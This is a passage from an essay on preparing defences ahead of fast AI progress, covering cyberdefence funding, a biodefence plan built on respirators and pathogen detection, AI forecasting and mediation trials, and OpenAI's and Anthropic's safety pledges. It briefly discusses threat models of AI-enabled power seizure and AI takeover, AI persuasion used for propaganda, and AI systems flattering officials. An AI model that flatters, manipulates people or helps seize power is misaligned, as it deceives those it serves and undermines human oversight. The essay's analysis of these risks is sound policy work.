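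Every stronger model may give defenders a new head start, but it will also find new flaws while they are still working through the old ones. Extra AI labour helps most in the slow steps. In the volunteer project's timetable, finding flaws ten times as fast would save 27 days, whereas halving the time to confirm and fix them would save about 67. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting the fixes to users. It originally committed 25 times as much in model credits as in donations to open-source organisations. Partners can also use the credits to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to understand each patch and take responsibility for it. Funders who want to use much more AI labour on cyberdefence later could start paying maintainers now, since a newcomer needs time to learn the code and earn the project's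 trust.

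## Biodefence: protective equipment, detection and countermeasures

Software patches can be copied at almost no cost, but every mask, air filter and vaccine dose must be manufactured and delivered, so AI labour can speed up only part of biodefence. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, explained a plan for all of biodefence in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. *The Four Pillars*, a post from October 2025, sets out the costs and gives targets for the end of 2027.

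The plan is for use when prevention has failed. An attacker could choose from too many engineered diseases for anyone to prepare a vaccine against each, so the plan relies first on defences that work against any disease. Every pathogen has to enter the body, and the lungs are the hardest route to block. Masks, clean indoor spaces and early detection would keep essential workers alive and basic services running while scientists developed drugs or vaccines. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the plan could cut the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half, though much of it has not yet been put into practice.

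The first three targets and all the costs in the table come from the plan. The vaccine target is a goal that other health organisations are pursuing.

| Defence | Target | Cost | What AI labour can shorten | What it cannot yet shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | 30 million reusable respirators for the US by the end of 2027 | Under $500 million | Design, delivery planning | Manufacture, approval, stockpiling |
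| Clean indoor spaces | By the end of 2027, a guide to making a building safe within two weeks | $5–10 million a year | Comparing methods, advising households | Physical tests, safety studies |
| Detection | By the end of 2027, recognition of any new pathogen a month before most people catch it | Under $100 million a year | Analysis of genetic sequences | Collecting and processing samples |
| Drugs and vaccines | A vaccine within 100 days | No estimate | Designing candidates, predicting side effects | Trials, factories, supply chains |

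### Respirators for 50 million workers

The plan favours elastomeric respirators, which are silicone or rubber half masks with replaceable filters. A typical one lets through about 1 particle in 100. Some new models also filter exhaled air, so if two people wear them, only about 1 particle in 10,000 passes between them. A worker can use the same filters for six months. These respirators muffle speech, collect condensation and do not seal well over a beard. At the time of the interview, Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn one for a full working week.

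The alternative is the disposable N95 mask. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million essential workers in the United States. In 2022 the national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, which would last these workers less than 11 days at one mask a day. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025), manufacturers can take months to raise production in an emergency, when the whole world depends on the same few foreign suppliers.

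A six-month supply would be 9 billion masks, about 8.5 billion more than the stockpile held. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 3M said it was on track to be making 2 billion respirators a year worldwide by the end of 2020. At that rate, it would need about 51 months to make the missing 8.5 billion, even if every respirator went to American essential workers. The figure is old and covers only one company, but production at three times that rate would still take 17 months.

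The same workers would need only 50 million reusable respirators. At the Federation of American Scientists' price of $20 to $40 each, these would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, compared with about $9 billion for disposables at $1 each. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that manufacturers can bring the price down to $10, for instance by using food-grade silicone and one filter instead of two. He puts the respirators' shelf life at 20 years, so protection would cost 50 cents per person per year. The Federation of American Scientists puts it at about 10 years for the mask and five for the filters, with an annual cost of around $3 per worker.

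Even reusable respirators take too long to make once an outbreak has started. To supply 30 million between October 2025 and the end of 2027, factories would have to make about 1.1 million a month. Snyder-Beattie points out that the Omicron variant of Covid-19 infected about 80 percent of China's population within six weeks. At that rate of production, factories would make about 1.5 million respirators in six weeks, enough for 3 percent of the 50 million workers.

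Approval also takes time. An American government programme tests and certifies respirators for use at work. In *Worker Safety at Risk in FY26 Budget*, the trade association ISEA objected to a proposal to stop funding the programme in fiscal 2026. The trade magazine ISHN later reported in *NIOSH approval of respirators alive and well after a close call* that approvals were continuing without delays but future funding was uncertain. AI could help a manufacturer prepare an application, but a laboratory still has to test the respirator.

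Employers who hand out these respirators normally have to arrange medical evaluations and other checks, which cause another delay. Officials could remove that delay at almost no cost by announcing now when they would relax these rules in a pandemic, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends.

### Clean indoor spaces

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. If a disease spreads only from person to person, they can do this safely at home, away from others. The plan also considers pathogens that persist in soil or dust. Its worst case is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Nearly all the scientists in the field agree that nobody should make them.

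The proposed protections are mostly cheap and already common. Triethylene glycol, a chemical used in processing natural gas, kills airborne germs when vaporised, and the United States makes enough to treat all its industrial floor space continuously. Studies in the 1940s found that glycol vapour could cut airborne germs about ten-thousandfold, but Snyder-Beattie expects closer to thirtyfold in a real building, because air keeps moving in and out. Households could also blow filtered air indoors to keep unfiltered air from leaking in. About 60 percent of American houses have furnace fans powerful enough for this, and people might be able to make the filters from household insulation.

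An AI model could use photographs of a house to tell its occupants which gaps to seal. But its advice would be unreliable until somebody had built the improvised filters, run them for weeks and measured the air. In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie knew of nobody working on this full time. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* has since suggested related projects, such as testing household textiles as filters. The foundation has also supported Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that develops respirators, glycol vapours and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs. Snyder-Beattie thinks far-UVC deserves more study but does not expect it to be installed everywhere within two years.

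### Detection

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have symptoms that the standard tests cannot explain. This can work quickly; scientists sequenced the Covid-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases in Wuhan. But it can fail for a disease that spreads long before it causes symptoms, as HIV did for decades.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio, looks for such diseases by sequencing genetic material in wastewater from more than 20 American sewage systems. It has also tried swabbing passengers on the Boston subway. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 the observatory would detect a new pathogen before 1 percent of a population had caught it. He called this "not very good", and the plan's target is 0.1 percent.

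The time gained from that improvement depends on how fast the disease spreads. In a simple model where infections double every three days, they go from 1 percent to half the population in 17 days, and from 0.1 percent in 27 days. Detecting the disease at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent therefore gives 10 more days of warning, but the project would need roughly ten times as much sampling. If infections double every 30 days, it gives about 100 more days. Wastewater sequencing is therefore most useful against diseases that spread slowly and without noticeable symptoms. Snyder-Beattie expects hospitals to remain better at catching outbreaks early enough to contain them.

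AI labour is well suited to analysing the samples, because software has to separate anything new from the large amount of ordinary human and bacterial DNA in each one. Attackers might use AI to make a pathogen harder to recognise, but Snyder-Beattie thinks defenders should keep the advantage, since checking a sequence ought to be easier than designing one. Better software won't help in cities where nobody collects samples.

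### Drugs and vaccines

AI could save the most research time on drugs and vaccines. Snyder-Beattie imagines a system that reads a new pathogen's genome, designs many molecules to block its working parts, and rejects those that look toxic or hard to manufacture. He suspects that anything that reproduces itself has some part a molecule could block. The defender can also choose several molecules after seeing the pathogen. Snyder-Beattie calls the idea speculative and does not expect such a system within two and a half years.

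People would still have to test the drug and make it in quantity. Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year, and some required more than 200 components from many countries. Suppose design takes 20 of the 100 days in the vaccine target, and AI does it in one. The vaccine would still take 81 days. To get it to 50 days, other people would have to save another month on trials and production, for example by preparing trial sites and factories before the outbreak.

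The cheap defences can make up for part of this delay. In the simple model, a disease detected at 0.1 percent reaches half the population in 27 days, long before a 100-day vaccine is ready. If masks and distancing lengthened the doubling time from three days to 12, it would take 108 days, and the first doses would arrive shortly before then.

### Why these defences cannot wait for AI

Snyder-Beattie aims to put the plan in place in about two and a half years, but Cotra's default estimate for the window is 12 months. A 30-month programme would have to start 18 months before the window opens to be ready when it closes, or a year before if AI saved six months of design work. Since nobody knows when the window will open, the safe course is to start now, as Cotra also advises for stockpiles.

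Factories could not make the plan's 30 million respirators in a day, but governments may be tempted to wait because an emergency makes money easy to find. Snyder-Beattie notes that the United States was spending about 41 percent of its GDP on the war effort at the end of the Second World War. Half of its present GDP would come to about $40 billion a day, enough to pay for the respirators 80 times over.

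A better argument for waiting is that AI might design a cheaper respirator. Suppose a year's delay cut the price from $30 to $10, saving $1 billion on 50 million respirators. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate that a pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19 has about an even chance of happening within 25 years, or about 2.7 percent a year. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the stockpile would be worth less than about $37 billion in such a pandemic, which is roughly one day of that emergency spending.

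Buyers can also benefit from better designs without delaying their purchases. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the government regularly raise its minimum standards, so that employers replace expired respirators with better ones. A stockpile of 50 million respirators with a 10-year shelf life would need about 5 million replacements a year, and each batch could use the latest design.

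Waiting makes more sense for drug design, because a later model might do in a week what would take chemists years now. A funder could leave some of that work to future AI and spend its money now on factories and trial sites.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, find the same problem across American defence. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that planners have relied on science advancing slowly enough for their building programmes to keep up, and that AI will speed it up beyond that pace. They also observe that governments have long been reluctant to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never materialise.

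### Whether attackers gain first

AI may help attackers before defenders have built anything. Attackers already have a large cost advantage. The United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its population, and Snyder-Beattie estimates that an attack could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times less. Generous and colleagues add that safeguards on AI models are brittle and that open-source models are not far behind the leading ones.

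The best experimental evidence on how much AI helps beginners is more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence modelling how a laboratory produces a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading mid-2025 models without safety filters. The core sequence was completed by 5.2 percent of the group with AI and 6.6 percent of the group without it.

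That is four people out of 77 against five out of 76, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of success. Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

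The AI models' advice was often unhelpful in practice. For one task, they frequently recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. This suggests that written tests of biological knowledge overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

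The trial is weaker evidence about the danger from current AI. Its models are more than a year old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but the participants worked alone and had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

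Trained people may gain more from AI help than beginners. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

Snyder-Beattie answers the objection by arguing that a filter works without anyone knowing what it has to stop. Using AI to design a new pathogen does not make the pathogen better at getting through a respirator. If attackers are likely to benefit from AI first, defenders have more reason to build defences early. He would hurry even if AI had only a 10 percent chance of speeding up the creation of biological weapons.

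His answer holds only if people have the equipment and use it properly. Snyder-Beattie considers human error one of the plan's main weaknesses. Another is that an attacker might combine a disease with cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, and damage the infrastructure that essential workers are supposed to keep running. A stockpile in one country would also leave its foreign suppliers unprotected. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, guessed there might be a billion essential workers worldwide, whose respirators would cost $10 billion at $10 each.

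### What funders have paid for

By August 2025 Snyder-Beattie's programme had given away hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for prevention, such as work on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on safeguards for AI models. The grants for the plan's physical defences and detection are smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory and $754,525 for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria. The Observatory grant is a small fraction of the nearly $100 million a year that the plan allows for detection.

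Coefficient Giving has also supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for critical infrastructure workers. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, has reported two grants for policy work on better respirators for vital workers. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving invited further biosecurity proposals, citing AI's potential to help attackers as one reason.

The US government's biomedical research agency, BARDA, funded the research behind the respirator that Snyder-Beattie demonstrated in the interview, and the Department of Defense had ordered some reusable respirators. He knew of no other large orders at the time. Many American states had begun getting rid of the protective equipment they bought in 2020 as it expired.

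The Federation of American Scientists proposes that employers hold part of the stockpile. Organisations that receive federal money for disaster preparedness would have to keep at least one reusable respirator for each critical worker, and could use that money to buy them. Regular orders would help keep factories open between pandemics, and workers would already have respirators at work when an outbreak began.

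## Institutions: AI tools for governments, negotiation and public judgement

Respirators protect people only if somebody buys them before an outbreak, and a slowdown of AI works only if rival companies or countries agree to it. AI could help people make such decisions sooner and better. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes that people worried about catastrophic risks should build AI applications for this purpose instead of waiting for the market to supply them.

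Some of these applications would help people judge what is true or likely, for instance by forecasting events or checking claims. Others would help people reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator might learn both sides' secrets, find terms that suit both and reveal nothing else. An AI arms inspector might search a laboratory and report only whether work there violated a treaty. The proposal also covers tools to counter specific dangers, such as AI for alignment research, computer security and detecting new pathogens.

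### Changing the order of arrival

Forethought does not think anyone could bring an application forward by decades, because companies usually build valuable products soon after they become possible. The gain might be a few weeks or months for a product with an obvious market, and many months or even years for one without. Even a few months can matter a great deal if they change whether a danger or its remedy arrives first. Suppose AI that can run a convincing mass propaganda campaign arrives in month 12, and a fact-checking system that people trust arrives in month 14. Speeding up the fact-checker by three months would put it in use a month before the propaganda. Otherwise it would arrive two months after, when the propaganda might already have decided an election.

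A two-month speed-up is more likely to put the remedy ahead of the danger when the two dates are close. If the remedy is equally likely to arrive at any time from 12 months before the danger to 12 months after, the speed-up changes which comes first in 2 cases out of 24, or about 8 percent. If the range is only three months either side, it does so in a third of cases. In the rest, the remedy would have been in time anyway or still comes too late, though a shorter delay may limit the damage. The relevant date is when people start using the tool, so two extra months of procurement would cancel the gain.

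Forethought suggests several ways to speed up the development of a chosen AI application. For an AI adviser that finds mistakes in government plans, a funder could collect past plans whose errors experts have identified, along with the planners' working notes. The funder could then build a test that counts the errors a model finds, which gives developers a target and may let them train the model automatically. Programmers could also write scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it search documents, use other programs and check its own answers. The next model may make the scaffolding obsolete, but the work is worthwhile if it helps during a critical period.

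Compute matters more as AI takes over the research, because whoever controls the chips can then choose which applications improve fastest. Other obstacles, such as a confusing interface or officials' doubts about privacy, have nothing to do with the model. A funder or company can do most of this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability usually requires others to agree.

Forethought suggested that perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already focus on such tools in 2025, and more than half later on. One reader replied that 5 percent would be closer, because politicians and businesses will pay for better forecasts and negotiation tools anyway, so safety specialists should concentrate on automating safety research. Forethought answered that these tools may not be among the most profitable, and that getting them even slightly earlier could be valuable. AI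 companies have since built many of the leading forecasting systems, largely as the reader expected. The case for outside funding is stronger for tools with few paying customers, such as those for checking compliance with treaties.

### Which decisions can wait for better AI

If people build an aligned superintelligence, they could ask it to solve their other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument for some problems, such as the search for new drugs. It also expects nanotechnology to arrive late enough that only a few people need to study it now.

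Other problems will arise before AI can solve them. A group might use only moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Far better AI might arrive a year later, but the group would control it and have no reason to use it to restore the old balance of power. According to the paper, this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI can take power more easily with willing human helpers who already have some power.

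People may also settle important rules before superintelligence arrives. Governments are already forming norms on autonomous weapons. In March 2025 the paper predicted major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Elections and appointments may also settle in advance who is in power when superintelligence arrives. Cotra's 12-month window would fit within one term of office, so the politicians in charge at the start might well remain in charge throughout.

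Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will give the other a fifth of the resources it brings. Suppose the value each country places on its share is the square root of that share, so a fifth is worth 45 percent as much as the whole. With even odds and no agreement, each expects a value of 0.5. With the agreement, the winner gets 0.89 and the loser 0.45, so each expects 0.67 and both should sign. But a country that puts its own chance of winning above about 81 percent does better without the agreement, so the opportunity could disappear well before the race ends. The two countries would also need a way to make the winner keep its promise, which is very hard, according to the paper.

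People can sometimes make it possible to wait. The paper suggests agreeing not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, so that society could first use superintelligence to consider how to govern them.

### Trials of AI forecasting

Forecasting tools are the easiest of these to test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger contrasted two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The election forecaster Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two.

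In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus tested ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems, or bots, on 99 questions about events in the following months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots and combined each group's answers into a single team forecast. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the humans did better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives their scores in the four previous contests as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.03, the last from the second quarter of 2025. Those earlier scores showed no clear improvement.

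The gap therefore closed suddenly, although 99 questions are too few to show that the teams are equally good. Nine of the ten professionals still had higher individual total scores than every bot. But hiring ten professionals for every question a ministry might ask would be slow and expensive, so AI that comes close to their accuracy could be very useful.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on questions from prediction platforms. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed that its system matched superforecasters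 on the benchmark, but described the benchmark as relatively easy.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the problem with the baseline and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

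Another doubt, raised in *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for questions from prediction platforms, and that price is already a good forecast. By 11 August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they received, and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters had not beaten it either. A system can therefore do well on these questions largely by repeating the price it is given, but a government's own questions often have no market price.

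Long-range forecasts are less well tested. According to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, another Good Judgment article, the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. A government choosing between three drafts of a treaty needs to know how likely a rival is to cheat within five years under each. It will sign at most one draft, so it can never check the forecasts for the others, and checking the forecast for the one it signs may take up to five years. Developers cannot easily train AI on questions like these, which is one cause of the uneven abilities that Cotra describes.

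AI forecasts can still serve as an inexpensive early warning. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents predictions and reasoning from three AI systems alongside predictions from experts on American democracy. Readers can compare the two sets and see which predictions came true. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a future in which officials could get such forecasts as easily as they now search the web.

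### Trials of AI mediation

Even if a forecast convinces two sides that they face the same danger, they still have to agree on what to do. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for common ground in a small group. Each member writes a short opinion, for instance on lowering the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the top statements. The members vote on these, criticise the one they choose and receive revised versions.

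The trial took place in 2023 with 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. A demographically representative part of the study covered nine public policy questions with about 200 participants, and groups there also moved closer together on some topics (*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, 2026). But nobody in these groups had to carry out what they endorsed, and people may concede more in a discussion than in a treaty.

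The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But each round on a single question still took about 15 minutes, and participants presumably spent most of that time reading, writing and voting. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator without reducing the work for participants. A citizens' assembly that considered 100 questions in this way would need about 25 hours from each participant.

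Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a more hostile situation. They recruited 164 people to play a seller whose buyer wanted a refund for a basketball jersey, after both had posted bad reviews of each other. An AI model played the buyer. Some disputes had no mediator, some had an AI mediator, and others had one of 50 volunteers without professional training as the mediator. Mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue.

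That knowledge helps a mediator find a trade. On average, buyers valued a full refund at 57 points out of 100 and keeping the bad review at 14, while sellers valued refusing the refund at 39 and removing the review at 30. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer removes the review, the two sides get a combined 87 points from these issues, compared with 53 if the seller refuses and the review stays. If either side walks away, both get nothing.

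The AI mediators suggested significantly more trades than the human mediators and were significantly better at reducing negative emotion. The evidence that they helped the two sides gain more overall was only marginally significant. The human mediators were also novices in a role-play with a bonus of at most $3, so the results are far from showing that AI could replace a diplomat. The biggest difference from diplomacy may be that governments rarely tell a mediator what they would give up.

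Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that sufficiently secure AI might overcome this reluctance by acting as an intermediary that both sides trust with sensitive information. Each government would need good evidence that the system neither leaks secrets nor favours the other side.

People would still have to approve the result. Suppose a treaty takes 12 months to negotiate and another 12 to ratify. If AI cuts the negotiation to one month, the treaty still takes 13 months, slightly longer than Cotra's default window. Legislators could read AI summaries and study the terms earlier, but voters may not accept a treaty that their representatives had no time to debate. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and other experts spent 20 years revising the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Medical practitioners and patient groups widely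 praised the result, partly because people felt heard, and a faster process would still have to give people that sense of being heard.

### The same tools for persuasion and control

An AI that is good at changing people's minds can correct mistakes or spread them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. In a controversial Swiss study cited by Generous and colleagues, AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 percent of the time, far more often than human persuaders did. Propagandists can use the same ability, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that they already spend around $10 billion a year. People may respond by distrusting every argument from AI, and so ignore good advice too.

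A mediator gives its operator a less visible kind of influence. In the Habermas Machine, the rule for counting predicted votes determines how much weight each view receives. The operator could choose a rule that protects minorities, or one that quietly favours the government's supporters. Views can also gain weight unintentionally, as when the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight after participants had criticised the first statements. Tessler and colleagues suggest building an explicit principle of fairness into the system and continuing to check that the AI follows it. Outsiders could do this checking only if the operator published the rule and gave them enough data.

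Forethought warns that coordination tools might help a small group take power and keep it. Tools that make promises binding could also let a blackmailer credibly commit to carrying out a threat. A system that lets outsiders verify an agreement is therefore safer to build early than one that enforces whatever its owner demands.

### Slow adoption by governments

Officials cannot benefit from a safe and accurate tool if they are not allowed to use it. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) warned that the US government was falling behind the private sector in using AI. If the gap widened, the government might be unable to respond to emergencies caused by AI or to supervise companies with much better tools than its own.

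Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (April 2026) found that federal agencies had been adopting AI faster in recent years, though a handful of large agencies accounted for much of the use. It drew on agencies' lists of their AI uses, federal job data, official memoranda and interviews with government technologists. Such lists show where agencies use AI, but not whether it improves their decisions.

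Access to the strongest models is harder to arrange for sensitive work. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues found that these models could barely be used for many of the most important defence tasks. They mainly blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement rules. They contrasted this with China, where AI companies and the military already work closely together.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that governments relax the rules on officials' use of AI, arrange confidentiality agreements with the main developers for future models, and start training staff now. A department that approves a secure system and a standard set of tests, rather than a single model, can replace the model whenever a better one passes. If it spends a year reviewing one model, that model will be a year old when staff start using it.

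Some governments may wait for a crisis and then adopt AI in a rush. Forethought suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice. A reader objected that officials would still have to approve and buy an outside team's tools and train staff to use them, which might take as long as building their own. Emergency teams would therefore help most if officials had agreed on the contracts, security checks and chain of command beforehand.

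Officials also have to want the advice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that they could already listen to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for personal acquaintance, loyalty or shared ideology. They may likewise prefer an AI system that flatters them. A minister who had spent two years comparing AI forecasts of budgets and hospital waiting times with the actual results would have better grounds for deciding when to trust an unwelcome forecast.

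## What OpenAI and Anthropic promised and what they did

A government has to buy and approve an AI tool before its staff can use it, but an AI company can move its own chips and engineers to safety work within days. Cotra's main worry is that the companies won't move many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have made public promises about safety, and their conduct since 2023 gives some evidence on whether she is right.

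### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The team planned to build an AI researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use a great deal of compute to run it on alignment research. This was an early version of the shift Cotra describes. Gan records that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work, over the four years.

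The words "to date" tie the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute was equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of that year, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The table uses the 2023 figure to compare three ways of reading the pledge.

| Reading of the pledge | H100 equivalents for safety at the end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute |
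|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, for all four years | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| One year's use of those chips, spread evenly over four years | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| A fifth of all OpenAI's compute as it grows | 340,000 | 20% |

"Secured" may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. But even if OpenAI had secured 400,000 chips, a fifth of them would have been less than 5 percent of its compute by the end of 2025. The pledge set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have kept it by providing most of the compute in the last year.

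Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune then reported, citing several anonymous sources familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

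OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. That July it replied to a group of US senators who had asked whether it would keep the pledge. OpenAI described a commitment of at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety over several years, and said this had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. Leaving out "to date" made the commitment larger. But safety is a much wider category than superintelligence alignment. It can include filters against misuse and tests of products about to go on sale, so OpenAI could meet the new target without doing any of the research it had originally promised.

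The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure showing whether it is on course under any of these readings.

### The share that safety gets now

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a higher figure in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), calling on AI developers to spend at least a third of their R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Budgets include salaries, so a company that spends heavily on safety staff could reach a third while giving safety a smaller share of its compute. But the leading companies spend most of their money on compute, so they would struggle to reach a third through salaries alone.

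Anthropic appears to be the only large AI company to have published a measured share of compute spent on safety. The 6 percent that Gan cites is from Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development and covers its R&D compute for one week in July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as examples of what counted as safety. Some work is hard to classify, and Gan notes that the figure relies on best-effort labels. If a third of the safety compute went to evaluations that Anthropic would have run anyway before selling a model, only 4 percent of R&D compute went to other safety work.

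Anthropic considers the figure conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company also calls compute an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

Anthropic's registration statement, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October, allows an estimate of safety's share of all the company's compute. According to Gan, the statement shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026. If R&D used the other 73 percent, safety received about 4.4 percent of the total. Free users and internal tools also used some of that 73 percent, so the actual share may be closer to 4 percent.

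Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, so 4 percent of its chips would be equivalent to at least 40,000 H100s. That is at least twice what OpenAI's pledge would have provided under the first reading, as 20 percent of an older, smaller total.

These figures are hard to check from outside. In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it plans as a whole instead of by individual workload. Gan concludes that AI companies do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that these companies regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors verify the reports.

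Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures such as the safety share. An early outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much they may have to leave out. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers. The assessment was about how much AI accelerates Anthropic's research, but a detailed account of the company's compute could be just as sensitive.

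Only rougher measures exist for other companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, compares the published output of three companies. It concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from 2023, and that people judging only by current output might rank it equal to a rival. The post acknowledges that its biggest fault is counting every publication equally, although a publication can mean something quite different at each company. Published work is also a poor measure of compute, since a short paper may report a huge experiment.

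### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic made its best-known promise in its responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, is quoted in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as saying that the company would stop building its AI tools if it believed their capabilities had outgrown its ability to control them.

A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. It relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

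This exception applies when a promise to stop would be most useful. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing and may do so without a promise. When several companies are within a month of each other, as Cotra expects at the start of the window, none has much of a lead, so the promise would not apply. The exception is still defensible, because stopping alone could let a less careful company take the lead.

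In June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Together, the two decisions suggest that Anthropic is willing to stop if others do too.

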